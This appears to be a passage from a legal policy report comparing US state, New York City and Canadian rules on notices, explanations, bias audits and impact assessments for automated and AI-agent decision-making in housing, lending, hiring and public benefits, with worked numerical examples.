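The last of these would matter to the 120 applicants whose files the letting agent closed as incomplete. Under the draft, each would learn which documents were missing, though probably after the flats had been let.

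A deployer would also breach the act if it could not explain how the software influenced the decision, or could not accurately give the principal reasons. This may be the hardest provision for users of language models to meet. Neither a vague letter nor an admission that nobody knows why the model ranked the person fortieth would satisfy it.

People could also ask for details of the software and its data. The deployer would have to provide these details immediately through a web page or telephone line, or within ten business days of a request by post or email. It would have to name each source of personal data, including the original source of any data that came through a data broker.

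The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, strongly objects to requiring deployers to name their sources. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on the Chamber's behalf that the act's phrase "types, categories, and sources" would not need the word "categories" if deployers had to name every source. This argument is weak because the act's categories are categories of data, and a list of named sources would not show what kind of data each one supplied. The Chamber's better objection is the practical one that deployers often do not know where a supplier's supplier got a record. The revised draft of 6 October is still written as if they do.

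### What Colorado gave up

The 2024 act mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act leaves out the earlier act's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and duty of reasonable care.

The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses had criticised the risk-management and assessment duties as too broad. The criticism has some merit, because much of the cost of an assessment is fixed and so falls hardest on small organisations, and a general duty of care doesn't make clear how much care is enough. Discrimination was also already illegal. The new act confirms that using ADMT is no defence to a discrimination claim, and that courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their part in the violation. It also voids most contract clauses that would make one of them pay for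 the other's discrimination.

A letter to one person cannot show a pattern. Suppose the letting company's tenant score marks down short rental histories, and most people who have one are recent immigrants. Each refused applicant would get a true and specific reason, that their rental history counted against them, but would not learn how often the company refused immigrants compared with everyone else, because the company would not have to work it out. An impact assessment would at least have made the company look for the problem before it refused anyone. The records that deployers must keep for three years do not fill this gap, since they only have to show compliance with the act's own duties.

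Detailed disclosures can help someone correct an error or ask for another look, and the draft rules would restore much of the disclosure that the legislature removed. Disclosures do much less against discrimination that appears only in aggregate results. For lenders, the legislature's change comes on top of the CFPB's removal of the federal effects test. The legislature could have met the strongest business objection while giving up less protection by keeping assessments for large deployers and exempting small ones.

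### California: the rules end where real human involvement begins

California's regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and apply only to businesses that the Act covers. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business is covered if it has annual revenue of more than roughly US$28 million, handles personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or makes more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no minimum size and includes non-profit organisations, so a small letting company could have to meet all of its requirements while being exempt from California's.

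In California, software is ADMT only if it processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who:

1. knows how to interpret and use the output
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
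3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions must be met. A senior manager who approves recommendations without opening the files fails the second, and a junior employee who studies every file but cannot overrule the software fails the third. If one person meets all three, the rules do not cover the decision, however much the software contributed to it.

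Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Colorado's list also includes insurance and public benefits, but California's does not.

#### The pre-use notice

A business must give notice at or before the point when it collects the personal information that it plans to process with ADMT. This notice is much fuller than Colorado's. Among other things, it must cover:

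- the right to opt out, and how to use it
- the right of access to information about the ADMT, and how to use it
- the ban on retaliating against people who use their rights
- which kinds of personal information influence the result
- what sort of output the software produces and what the business does with it, including whether anything else counts in the decision
- what part a human plays
- how the business would decide if the person opted out.

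Colorado requires most of this detail only after an adverse outcome. California gives people the detail while they can still act on it, but thousands of applicants who are later accepted will also receive explanations of the systems. For an agent, the list of information is the hardest part to write, as in a standing statement.

#### Opting out, and the exceptions

A person can generally opt out of having ADMT make a significant decision about them, and the business must then decide in another way. There are three main exceptions. First, any business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Second, a business need not offer it in hiring or admissions if it uses the ADMT solely to assess a person's ability to perform, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Third, a similar exception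 covers software that allocates work or sets pay.

Many businesses will probably prefer offering an appeal to offering an opt-out. With an opt-out, a business needs a second, manual process for anyone who asks for it before a decision is made, whereas only some of the people who are refused will appeal. An employer that relies on the hiring exception needs evidence that its tool works and does not discriminate, so California's rules still push some businesses towards the kind of testing that Colorado dropped.

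#### The right of access

In California, a person can ask after the decision what the business used the ADMT for and how it processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output. The business must also explain the outcome, how the output contributed to it, and how it will use the output in future decisions about them. Colorado requires an explanation even if the person doesn't ask for one, but only after an adverse outcome. California's right of access applies whatever the outcome, but the person has to know about it and ask. The California regulations have no separate right to correct data used by ADMT, though the CCPA has a general right to correct.

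### A recommendation that the manager usually follows

A common arrangement shows the difference between the two triggers. Suppose a large landlord receives 100 rental applications. Software recommends accepting or refusing each one, and a manager reads every recommendation and makes the decision. The software recommends refusing 40 applicants and accepting 60. The manager accepts 2 of the 40 and refuses 3 of the 60, so the manager's decision matches the software's recommendation in the other 95 cases.

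Colorado's act lists a recommendation as an example of an output that can affect an outcome. The draft rules go further and presume material influence in certain cases. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the department proposed two alternative standards in August, both with this presumption. The October draft kept one of them. Crenshaw says the department presumes material influence if the output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The landlord would therefore owe explanations to 38 people unless it could rebut the presumption. The presumption would not cover the 3 people refused against the software's advice.

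Whether California's rules apply depends on how the manager uses the recommendations, which the 95% figure doesn't establish. If the manager understands each recommendation, weighs it against the references and income records, and is free to depart from it, the landlord owes nothing to any of the 100 applicants. If the manager just clicks through the recommendations, the software has substantially replaced the human decision in every case, including the 59 acceptances.

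| | Manager analyses each file | Manager approves without analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, before the decision | Notice to all 100, since the landlord cannot know in advance which cases the software will influence | Notice to all 100 |
| Colorado, after the decision | Explanations to 38 people, or fewer if the landlord can show that the software made no difference | Explanations to 38 people |
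| California, before the decision | Nothing | Full notice to all 100, with an opt-out unless the landlord offers an appeal |
| California, after the decision | Nothing | Access on request for any of the 100 |

A decision can fall under Colorado's act even if a manager carefully reviews every file, because the manager may still give the tool's recommendation real weight, which makes it more than a minimal factor. Fisher Phillips (2026), an employment law firm, advises employers to expect the act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

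Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A well-trained manager and an accurate tool will often agree, so the presumption will apply more often the better they both are. The objection is statistically right, because the manager might have reached 36 of the 38 refusals without the software, and the list of decisions would not show which 2 the software changed. But only the landlord can find out, and the presumption is rebuttable. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepts independent review of substantial information, consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision. A landlord could have the manager write down a provisional decision before opening the recommendation, and then compare the two.

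Colorado's trigger suits this case better than California's. The software advised refusing the 38 people, and the manager, who almost always takes its advice, refused them. They have good reason to want to know what that advice was based on. Under the California test, whether they learn anything depends on the manager's diligence, which they cannot observe, and a landlord that judges its own manager diligent sends no notice that might prompt anyone to check. The California test has the advantage of giving businesses a strong reason to train reviewers and let them overrule the software. Colorado gives them less reason to do so, and Crenshaw argues that the presumption seems to remove the incentive for human review.

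### Rules, a lawsuit and Congress in December 2026

California's regulations are final, but Colorado's rules were still in draft in the autumn. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a draft on 11 August, a hearing on 26 October and adoption before 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others complained at the hearing that the rules conflict with existing laws and leave too little time to prepare. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

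The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber pointed out that this statement does not bind it later. The Chamber expected the final rules shortly before the start date. Until the rules are adopted, a deployer can safely base its letters on the list in the act and treat the draft's details, such as naming every data source, as likely additions.

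The litigation began in April 2026, when the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The order still mattered after May because the old act's repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended on 8 October.

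Lawyers have disagreed about what this means for the new act's start date. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gave the date as 1 January 2027 unless the xAI case delayed it. Davis Polk says the date depends on the Attorney General finishing the rules in time. Neither condition appears in the act. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, treated 1 January as the date for both states, and deployers would be wise to do the same.

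The larger uncertainty is whether the federal government will override these state laws. Congress can displace state law, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power, but a president cannot do it by order alone. EPIC has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's position that no agency can erase these laws is too absolute as a general claim, so each dispute will be about what Congress has authorised.

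The Trump administration objects mainly to Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal singled out the ban, which the legislature had already voted to repeal. A duty to tell people why they were refused a flat is a less obvious target.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development. On that wording, the override would be more likely to cover Colorado's documentation duties for developers than the notices and explanations that deployers owe, and it might not cover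 California's deployer duties at all. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could still produce a federal standard.

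## Hiring rules in New York City, Illinois and other US states

From January, Colorado employers must tell rejected applicants what part software played in the decision, but they don't have to calculate whether the software rejects women more often than men. New York City employers have had to do so since 2023 under Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring software. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports that few employers comply and that no other jurisdiction has copied the law. The workplace laws that Illinois, Connecticut and California have passed since 2023 rely on notices, and Minnesota's general privacy law lets people question a result.

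### Which tools New York City covers

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies to jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. Screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer cannot avoid the law by leaving the final choice to a manager.

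The law covers a tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed both parts of that test. Under the first part, a computer must have helped choose the inputs and their weights. The law therefore does not cover a scorecard whose points a manager set by hand, but it may cover the same scorecard if its points were fitted to past hiring data.

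The tool must also produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, and the employer must do one of the following:

- rely on that output alone
- give it more weight than any other criterion
- use it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

An employer that gives equal weight to a CV score, an interview and references falls outside New York City's test, even though the score supplies a third of the result. In Colorado, a factor of that size would easily count as more than minimal. It is also easy to dispute whether the New York test covers an employer, because the employer sets the weights and is usually the only one who knows them.

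### The impact ratio, worked through

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the impact ratio is 1.00 for men and 0.60 for women.

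The method comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to select 24 women to reach that ratio. The city sets no pass mark, and the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer that keeps using the tool can still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law, and some of the evidence will be in the results it has published.

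The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations of sex and race. A combined group can have a lower ratio than any sex or racial group has separately. In one of the department's worked examples, the ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, but Black men have a ratio of 0.81. Some combined groups are also very small. Another example has 168 applicants, of whom four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, which gives the group a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this group makes up 2.4%, so the exemption doesn't apply.

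When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group above it. This can give a very different ratio from comparing the share of each group that the employer selects using the same tool. Suppose 55 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82. If the employer then interviews only the 48 highest scorers, and those are 30 men and 18 women, the ratio for interviews is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.60.

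The auditor must normally use data from real use of the tool. Employers can pool their data, even if they used the tool to fill different types of jobs. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data and explain why. The auditor may not guess an applicant's race or sex from other information.

The racial categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to abolish the form. Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) says that employers' duties stay in place until there is a final rule. Seyfarth adds that the EEOC is also reconsidering the guidelines behind the impact ratio. The city could keep its audit without the form or the guidelines, but it would have to rewrite the definitions that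 refer to them.

### What the public and the candidates see

Before using the tool, an employer must post the date of the latest audit, a summary of its results and the date it began using the tool. The summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's selection or scoring rate and impact ratio, and the number of people the auditor could not place in a group. The employer must keep all this on its website for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

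Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must say that the employer uses such a tool, which qualifications or characteristics it assesses, and how to request an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation, though the rules do not require anyone to provide the alternative process. A general notice on the employer's jobs page is enough. It need not mention a particular vacancy, so an employer can use the same notice for years. Employers do not have to give rejected candidates reasons.

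### What an agent does to the ratio

The impact ratio is easiest to interpret when a tool handles everyone the same way, as a scoring model does. A gap between two groups then comes from one fixed procedure, and last year's gap is a fair guide to next year's. An agent may instead ask one candidate two questions and another six, look up one candidate's former employer, and drop a third for a missing certificate. An auditor can still divide one group's rate by another's, such as 18% by 30%, but the result averages over many procedures, some of which the agent may never repeat.

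The problem is worst for interview scores. If the agent asked one candidate harder questions than another, a score of 70 does not mean the same thing for both, and the median of such scores means little. Pooling data from several employers makes this worse, because each will have given its agent different instructions.

It also becomes harder to decide where to start counting. Suppose the agent filters the 200 applicants, interviews 60 of the men and 36 of the women, and then puts forward half of each group. The ratio is 1.00 for the interview stage but 0.60 for the whole process, because all of the difference arose in the filter. The city's definition of a selection rate counts from everyone who applied, which gives the right answer here only if the employer treats the filter and the interview as a single tool. An employer that bought an "AI interviewer" might in good faith send the auditor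 only the interview data.

The law's audit and notice duties begin too late to cover an agent's search for candidates. According to the department's answers, they do not apply when a tool scans a bank of CVs, contacts possible candidates or invites applications. For example, an agent might search a bank of 500 men and 500 women and invite 100 men and 60 women to apply. All of them apply, and the agent puts forward 30 men and 18 women. The published audit would count from the applications, which gives both groups a rate of 30% and a ratio of 1.00, so it would show no disparity. Counted from the whole bank, the rates are 6% for men and 3.6% for women, and the ratio is 0.60.

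Incomplete applications raise a similar difficulty, because the rules define a candidate as someone who has submitted the necessary items in the required format. If an agent follows up on missing documents but gives up on some people sooner than others, it may exclude those people from the audit as well as from consideration for the job.

Even so, one great advantage of counting results for agents is that nobody has to explain how the agent reached them. An auditor can establish that an agent ranks women low without knowing why it ranked a particular woman fortieth. The prescribed calculations are a minimum. A careful auditor could also count results separately at each stage, beginning with the search, and run the agent repeatedly on the same test files to see how much its choices vary, though the rules do not require this.

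### Illinois: a duty in force without its rules

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. The amendment covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment, and it forbids uses of AI that discriminate against protected groups. The legislature left the circumstances, timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights.

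The Illinois Department of Human Rights published draft rules on 15 May 2026. It withdrew them on 2 June, citing a need to work with other state agencies, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026). It does not appear to have proposed a replacement. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that the act's notice requirement still applies. Employers must therefore give notice without official guidance on what to include.

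The withdrawn draft is still the best indication of what the department wants. Under the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), an employer "uses" AI whenever its output "influences or facilitates" a covered decision. How much weight the output carries makes no difference, unless the use is merely incidental. Job applicants would get the notice in the job posting. Current employees would get it every year, and again within 30 days after the employer adopts a new or "substantially updated" system. The notice would name:

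- the system's developer, product and vendor
- the decision it influences, and the types of job concerned
- its purpose and the categories of personal data it processes
- a contact for questions, and how to request an accommodation.

The draft's examples include directing recruiting activities at targeted groups and analysing data about prospective employees from third parties. These would probably cover the search of the CV bank that New York City leaves out. But a person whom the agent passed over would learn of it only if they happened to read the employer's website or job posting. The draft also leaves "substantially updated" undefined. If an employer's agent runs on another company's language model, the supplier may replace that model several times a year, and the employer would have to judge each time whether the change was substantial.

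SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* notes that the amendment has no enforcement scheme of its own. Workers rely on existing routes, either a charge under the state's human rights procedure or a civil lawsuit. Colorado's act, by contrast, gives applicants no right to sue.

### Minnesota: questioning a profile

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, covers profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person. When profiling contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person has the right to "question the result of the profiling", to learn the reason for the decision and, if feasible, to learn what they could have done to get a different one. Residents can use the Minnesota Attorney General's *MCDPA Template Letter* to also request the personal data used, a review of the outcome and a reply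 within 45 days.

The advice on what would have changed the result tells people more than an American credit notice does. The refused borrower in the scorecard example could learn that a perfect rental history would have been enough. If an agent ranked the person against hundreds of others, a company might reasonably say that such advice was not feasible.

The act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected job applicant probably cannot use the right, though someone refused a lease or loan can. Small businesses are largely exempt.

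### The laws of 2026 in Connecticut and California

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) includes hiring rules. From 1 October 2027, employers must give notice if a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, which LexBlog explains as a factor that meaningfully alters the outcome. This test looks narrower than Colorado's, which also covers outputs that alter how someone makes the decision. But as in Colorado, the notice comes before the decision, so it is sensible to notify everyone.

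According to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*, the notice must identify the tool, its purpose, the categories and sources of data, and how the tool will assess them. Connecticut requires no bias audit, but it lets an employer facing a discrimination claim present evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives cautious employers some reason to calculate impact ratios anyway.

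California's new law concerns discipline and dismissal more than hiring. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must give them written notice afterwards, according to CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 947* (2026). If the employee asks, the employer must also describe the employee's own data that the software primarily used. Earlier, stronger versions of the bill would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of that data, covered the deactivation of workers' accounts and allowed workers to sue.

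The bill seems to have been written with scoring models in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes the systems concerned as typically predictive ones that produce "simplified outputs", the term New York City uses. An agent that reads an employee's messages, assembles a case for dismissal and hands it to a manager produces a more complex output. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the manager "primarily" relied on it.

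| Law | Trigger | What is disclosed | To whom | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Output is the sole or heaviest factor, or overrules others, in hiring or promotion | Audit summary; use of the tool and what it assesses | The public; candidates and employees living in the city | City consumer and worker protection department |
| Illinois | Use of AI in employment decisions | The fact of use; details await rules | Employees and applicants | State human rights procedure; courts |
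| Minnesota | Profiling behind a decision with significant effects | Reason, data and, if feasible, what would have changed the result | The person, on request | Attorney General |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Output meaningfully alters an employment outcome | Tool, purpose, data, sources and method of assessment | Applicants and employees | Attorney General |
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Notice afterwards; description of data on request | The affected employee | Labor Commissioner; public prosecutors |

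These differences change what an employer must do when it uses the same agent in different places. Suppose the agent searches a CV bank, interviews those who apply and ranks them for a manager, who gives equal weight to the ranking, references and a second interview. In New York City the employer does not have to arrange an audit or give notice. In Illinois it should notify every applicant, and in Connecticut it will probably have to from October 2027. SB 947 does not apply, because nobody has lost a job. People the agent found in the CV bank but never invited would receive nothing addressed to them under any of these laws.

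## Canada: published assessments for government, notice and reasons in Quebec

Canadian federal departments must assess an automated system with a scored questionnaire and publish the result before using it. New York City's auditors, by contrast, normally work from data on how a hiring tool has already treated people. The Canadian rule applies only to government. In Quebec, a provincial privacy act requires companies to give notice and reasons, and employers in Ontario must include a disclosure statement in their job advertisements. A federal bill that would have given people a right to an explanation from private companies died in January 2025.

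### Which departments and systems the Directive binds

The federal rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019. The secretariat of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, oversees the Directive and last amended it on 24 June 2025. The Directive is an internal government rule, not a statute, so it does not apply to private companies.

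According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The largest exception is the Canada Revenue Agency, which its own legislation exempts. The Directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that it has significantly modified since. It also applies to pilots if their output affects real people. It does not cover national security systems, though the secretariat asks departments to follow as much of it as they can for these systems.

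The requirements apply to "administrative decisions", meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include assessing a benefit claim, letting someone into the country, appointing a public servant and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The requirements also protect federal employees and people outside Canada.

A system that only assists an official is covered. The guide includes any assessment, recommendation, score or summary that an officer sees while deciding, and any intermediate decision. It lists a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, so a system like GPTea, the fictional Australian chatbot, would be covered. It also lists a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility, which Colorado's act would generally leave out.

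The immigration department, IRCC, runs a typical assisting system. *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* describes software that can find an applicant eligible for a work permit extension. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. An officer can also approve an applicant's eligibility when the software does not.

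The exclusions cover work that needs no judgment, such as calculating a fee from published prices, applying a legal age limit, or checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. They don't cover an agent's decision to close a file because a payslip looks out of date, since that requires judgment.

### The questionnaire and the score

The department's first step is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second set of results on the government's open data portal. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards.

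| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the points from the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
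2. Add the points from the safeguard questions to get the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score as it is.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a federal department pays a housing benefit. Its AI agent reads each application, consults two databases and recommends approval or refusal to an officer. The department scores 10 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 29 for impact and 34 for data. The raw score is 95, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II, but 61 points would leave it at Level III. Any raw score from 87 to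 99 can drop from Level III to Level II in this way.

One safeguard point on the questionnaire is easy to gain. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the points scored for each answer about a real tool, though on an older version of the questionnaire. The tool sorts requests to recalculate employment insurance benefits so that the program can close those unlikely to change anyone's payment. The department claimed one safeguard point for keeping the information in a closed system not connected to any other, but it had answered elsewhere on the form that the tool connects to other IT systems.

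That tool scored 30, which put it at Level I, the lowest. Questions about data contributed 18 points and questions about impact 9. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". It explained that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that the worst case is closing a claim that should have led to a higher benefit. The effect might not be small for someone living on that benefit.

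Scores from different versions of the assessment are not comparable. Another employment insurance assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, records a lower raw score (27) but a higher level (II), which could not happen on a single scale. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the secretariat's team calls the assessment a work in progress.

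Departments also must select the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for safeguard questions, because the department gets no credit for a protection it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, it can understate the risk, so a department that knows little about its system can end up at a lower level than one that has investigated it.

### What each impact level requires

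The level determines how much the department must tell people and how much a person must be involved. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these requirements:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same, plus published documentation on the system | Same as Level III |
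| Explanation | General one, published, for common results | Individual one with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

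The June 2025 amendment followed a consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which was stricter in several places. The draft required a plain-language notice even at Level I. From Level II, it required individual explanations to cover the principal factors, such as the scoring or weights, and how officers used the output. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality checks and could override the system, and departments would have to record complaints and overrides. The binding wording is in the amended Directive, and a department would be unwise to plan a Level I system without a notice.

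Moving the housing benefit from Level III to Level II lets the agent refuse claims without an officer, and the head of the department no longer has to approve the agent. Applicants still get an explanation if the agent refuses their claims.

Peer review is meant to catch mistakes in the score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the department's answers against the evidence and confirms the level, then assesses issues such as data quality, fairness and privacy. The department must publish the review or a summary before the system goes live. But the department chooses the reviewer, and systems it scores at Level I are not reviewed, so a high-risk system wrongly scored at Level I goes unchecked. Requiring an outside expert to confirm every Level I score, without the rest of the review, would close that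 gap at low cost.

A witness who had worked on the Directive told members of Parliament that people implementing it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca.

### An agent that changes after its assessment

The federal system on the Open Government Portal that most resembles an agent is probably one in the Temporary Foreign Worker Program, which uses an AI-generated report to gather data from several internal sources. The department published its assessment in October 2025. The tasks of a report generator like this are fairly stable, but an agent's can expand quickly.

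Suppose that six months after approval, the housing department starts letting its agent search the public web, email applicants to ask for documents, and close a file if nobody replies within two weeks. Under the scope guide, upgrading a system's functioning calls for a new assessment, so the department has to answer the questionnaire again, as it should.

The new score may hardly differ from the old one. The questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) cover whether the system uses data from multiple sources, connects to other IT systems and analyses unstructured data such as text. The agent already had a "yes" for all three when it read application letters and consulted two databases, so a twentieth data source changes none of these answers. No question covers which tools the system can use, which actions it can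 take without approval, or whether it chooses its own next step.

Of the three changes, only the power to close files should clearly affect the score, because the department would have to change its answer from partial to full automation. It would do so only if it recognised that closing a file is a decision. The published descriptions of the system's role and output would also change, and a careful reader would learn more from them than from the score.

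Some changes never lead to a new assessment. The scope guide exempts retraining that does not significantly affect what a model can do. If a supplier replaces the language model behind the agent, the department must make the same judgement as an employer would have under Illinois's withdrawn draft. The agent can also behave differently without being modified, for example by searching the web about one applicant in ten in the first month and about most of them by the sixth. A question about whether the algorithm will "continue to learn and evolve as it is used" does not reveal this, because a department using a fixed model could truthfully answer no.

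Between modifications, the department relies on monitoring and scheduled reviews, and it decides how often to hold the reviews. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV, large numbers of clients and fast-changing conditions. In its 2025 submission, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the advocacy group AIGS Canada called for continuous monitoring of advanced AI and for mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

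A simpler fix under the present rules is for a department to assess everything the agent has permission to do, instead of the job it is expected to do. The department would list the agent's tools and the actions it can take without approval, attach the list to the published assessment, and have the surrounding software block anything else. Adding to the list would then count as a change of scope. This would not make the score more sensitive, but outsiders could see when an assessment was out of date. Private companies could do the same, since the questionnaire is open source and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page invites others to use it.

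### Quebec: decisions that software makes alone

Companies in Quebec do not have to publish an assessment, but a privacy policy alone does not meet their duty to a person affected by an automated decision. Section 12.1 of the province's Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector, in force since 22 September 2023, applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing" of that information. A parallel section in another act covers Quebec's public bodies.

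Section 12.1 does not cover software that only recommends a refusal to a manager who really decides, although the Directive would cover the same arrangement in a federal department. How far a manager's approval takes an agent's work outside section 12.1 depends on which step counts as the decision. Every law limited to fully automated decisions has this problem. Section 12.1 applies regardless of how minor the decision is or how small the business is. For example, it covers a small shop whose software uses a customer's personal information to refuse a refund automatically.

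The business must tell the person that the decision was automated, either before or when it tells them the decision. One sentence in a refusal letter is enough, so unlike Colorado's notice, this one can come too late to act on. The deadline also depends on the business announcing its decision, so if an agent closes a file and nobody writes to the applicant, it is unclear from the text when the notice is due.

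If the person asks, the business must tell them:

- what personal information it used to make the decision
- the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters, that led to it
- that they have a right to have that information corrected.

The lender in the scorecard example would have to name income and length of employment, as it would in the United States. "Parameters" seems to cover more than those factors. On a natural reading, it includes the points available for each factor and the pass mark of 60, since those settings turned the applicant's facts into a refusal. The lender could take them from the card. For an agent that ranked someone fortieth, the nearest equivalents are its instructions, the criteria it was told to apply and the records it consulted. The business can give these accurately only if it kept them.

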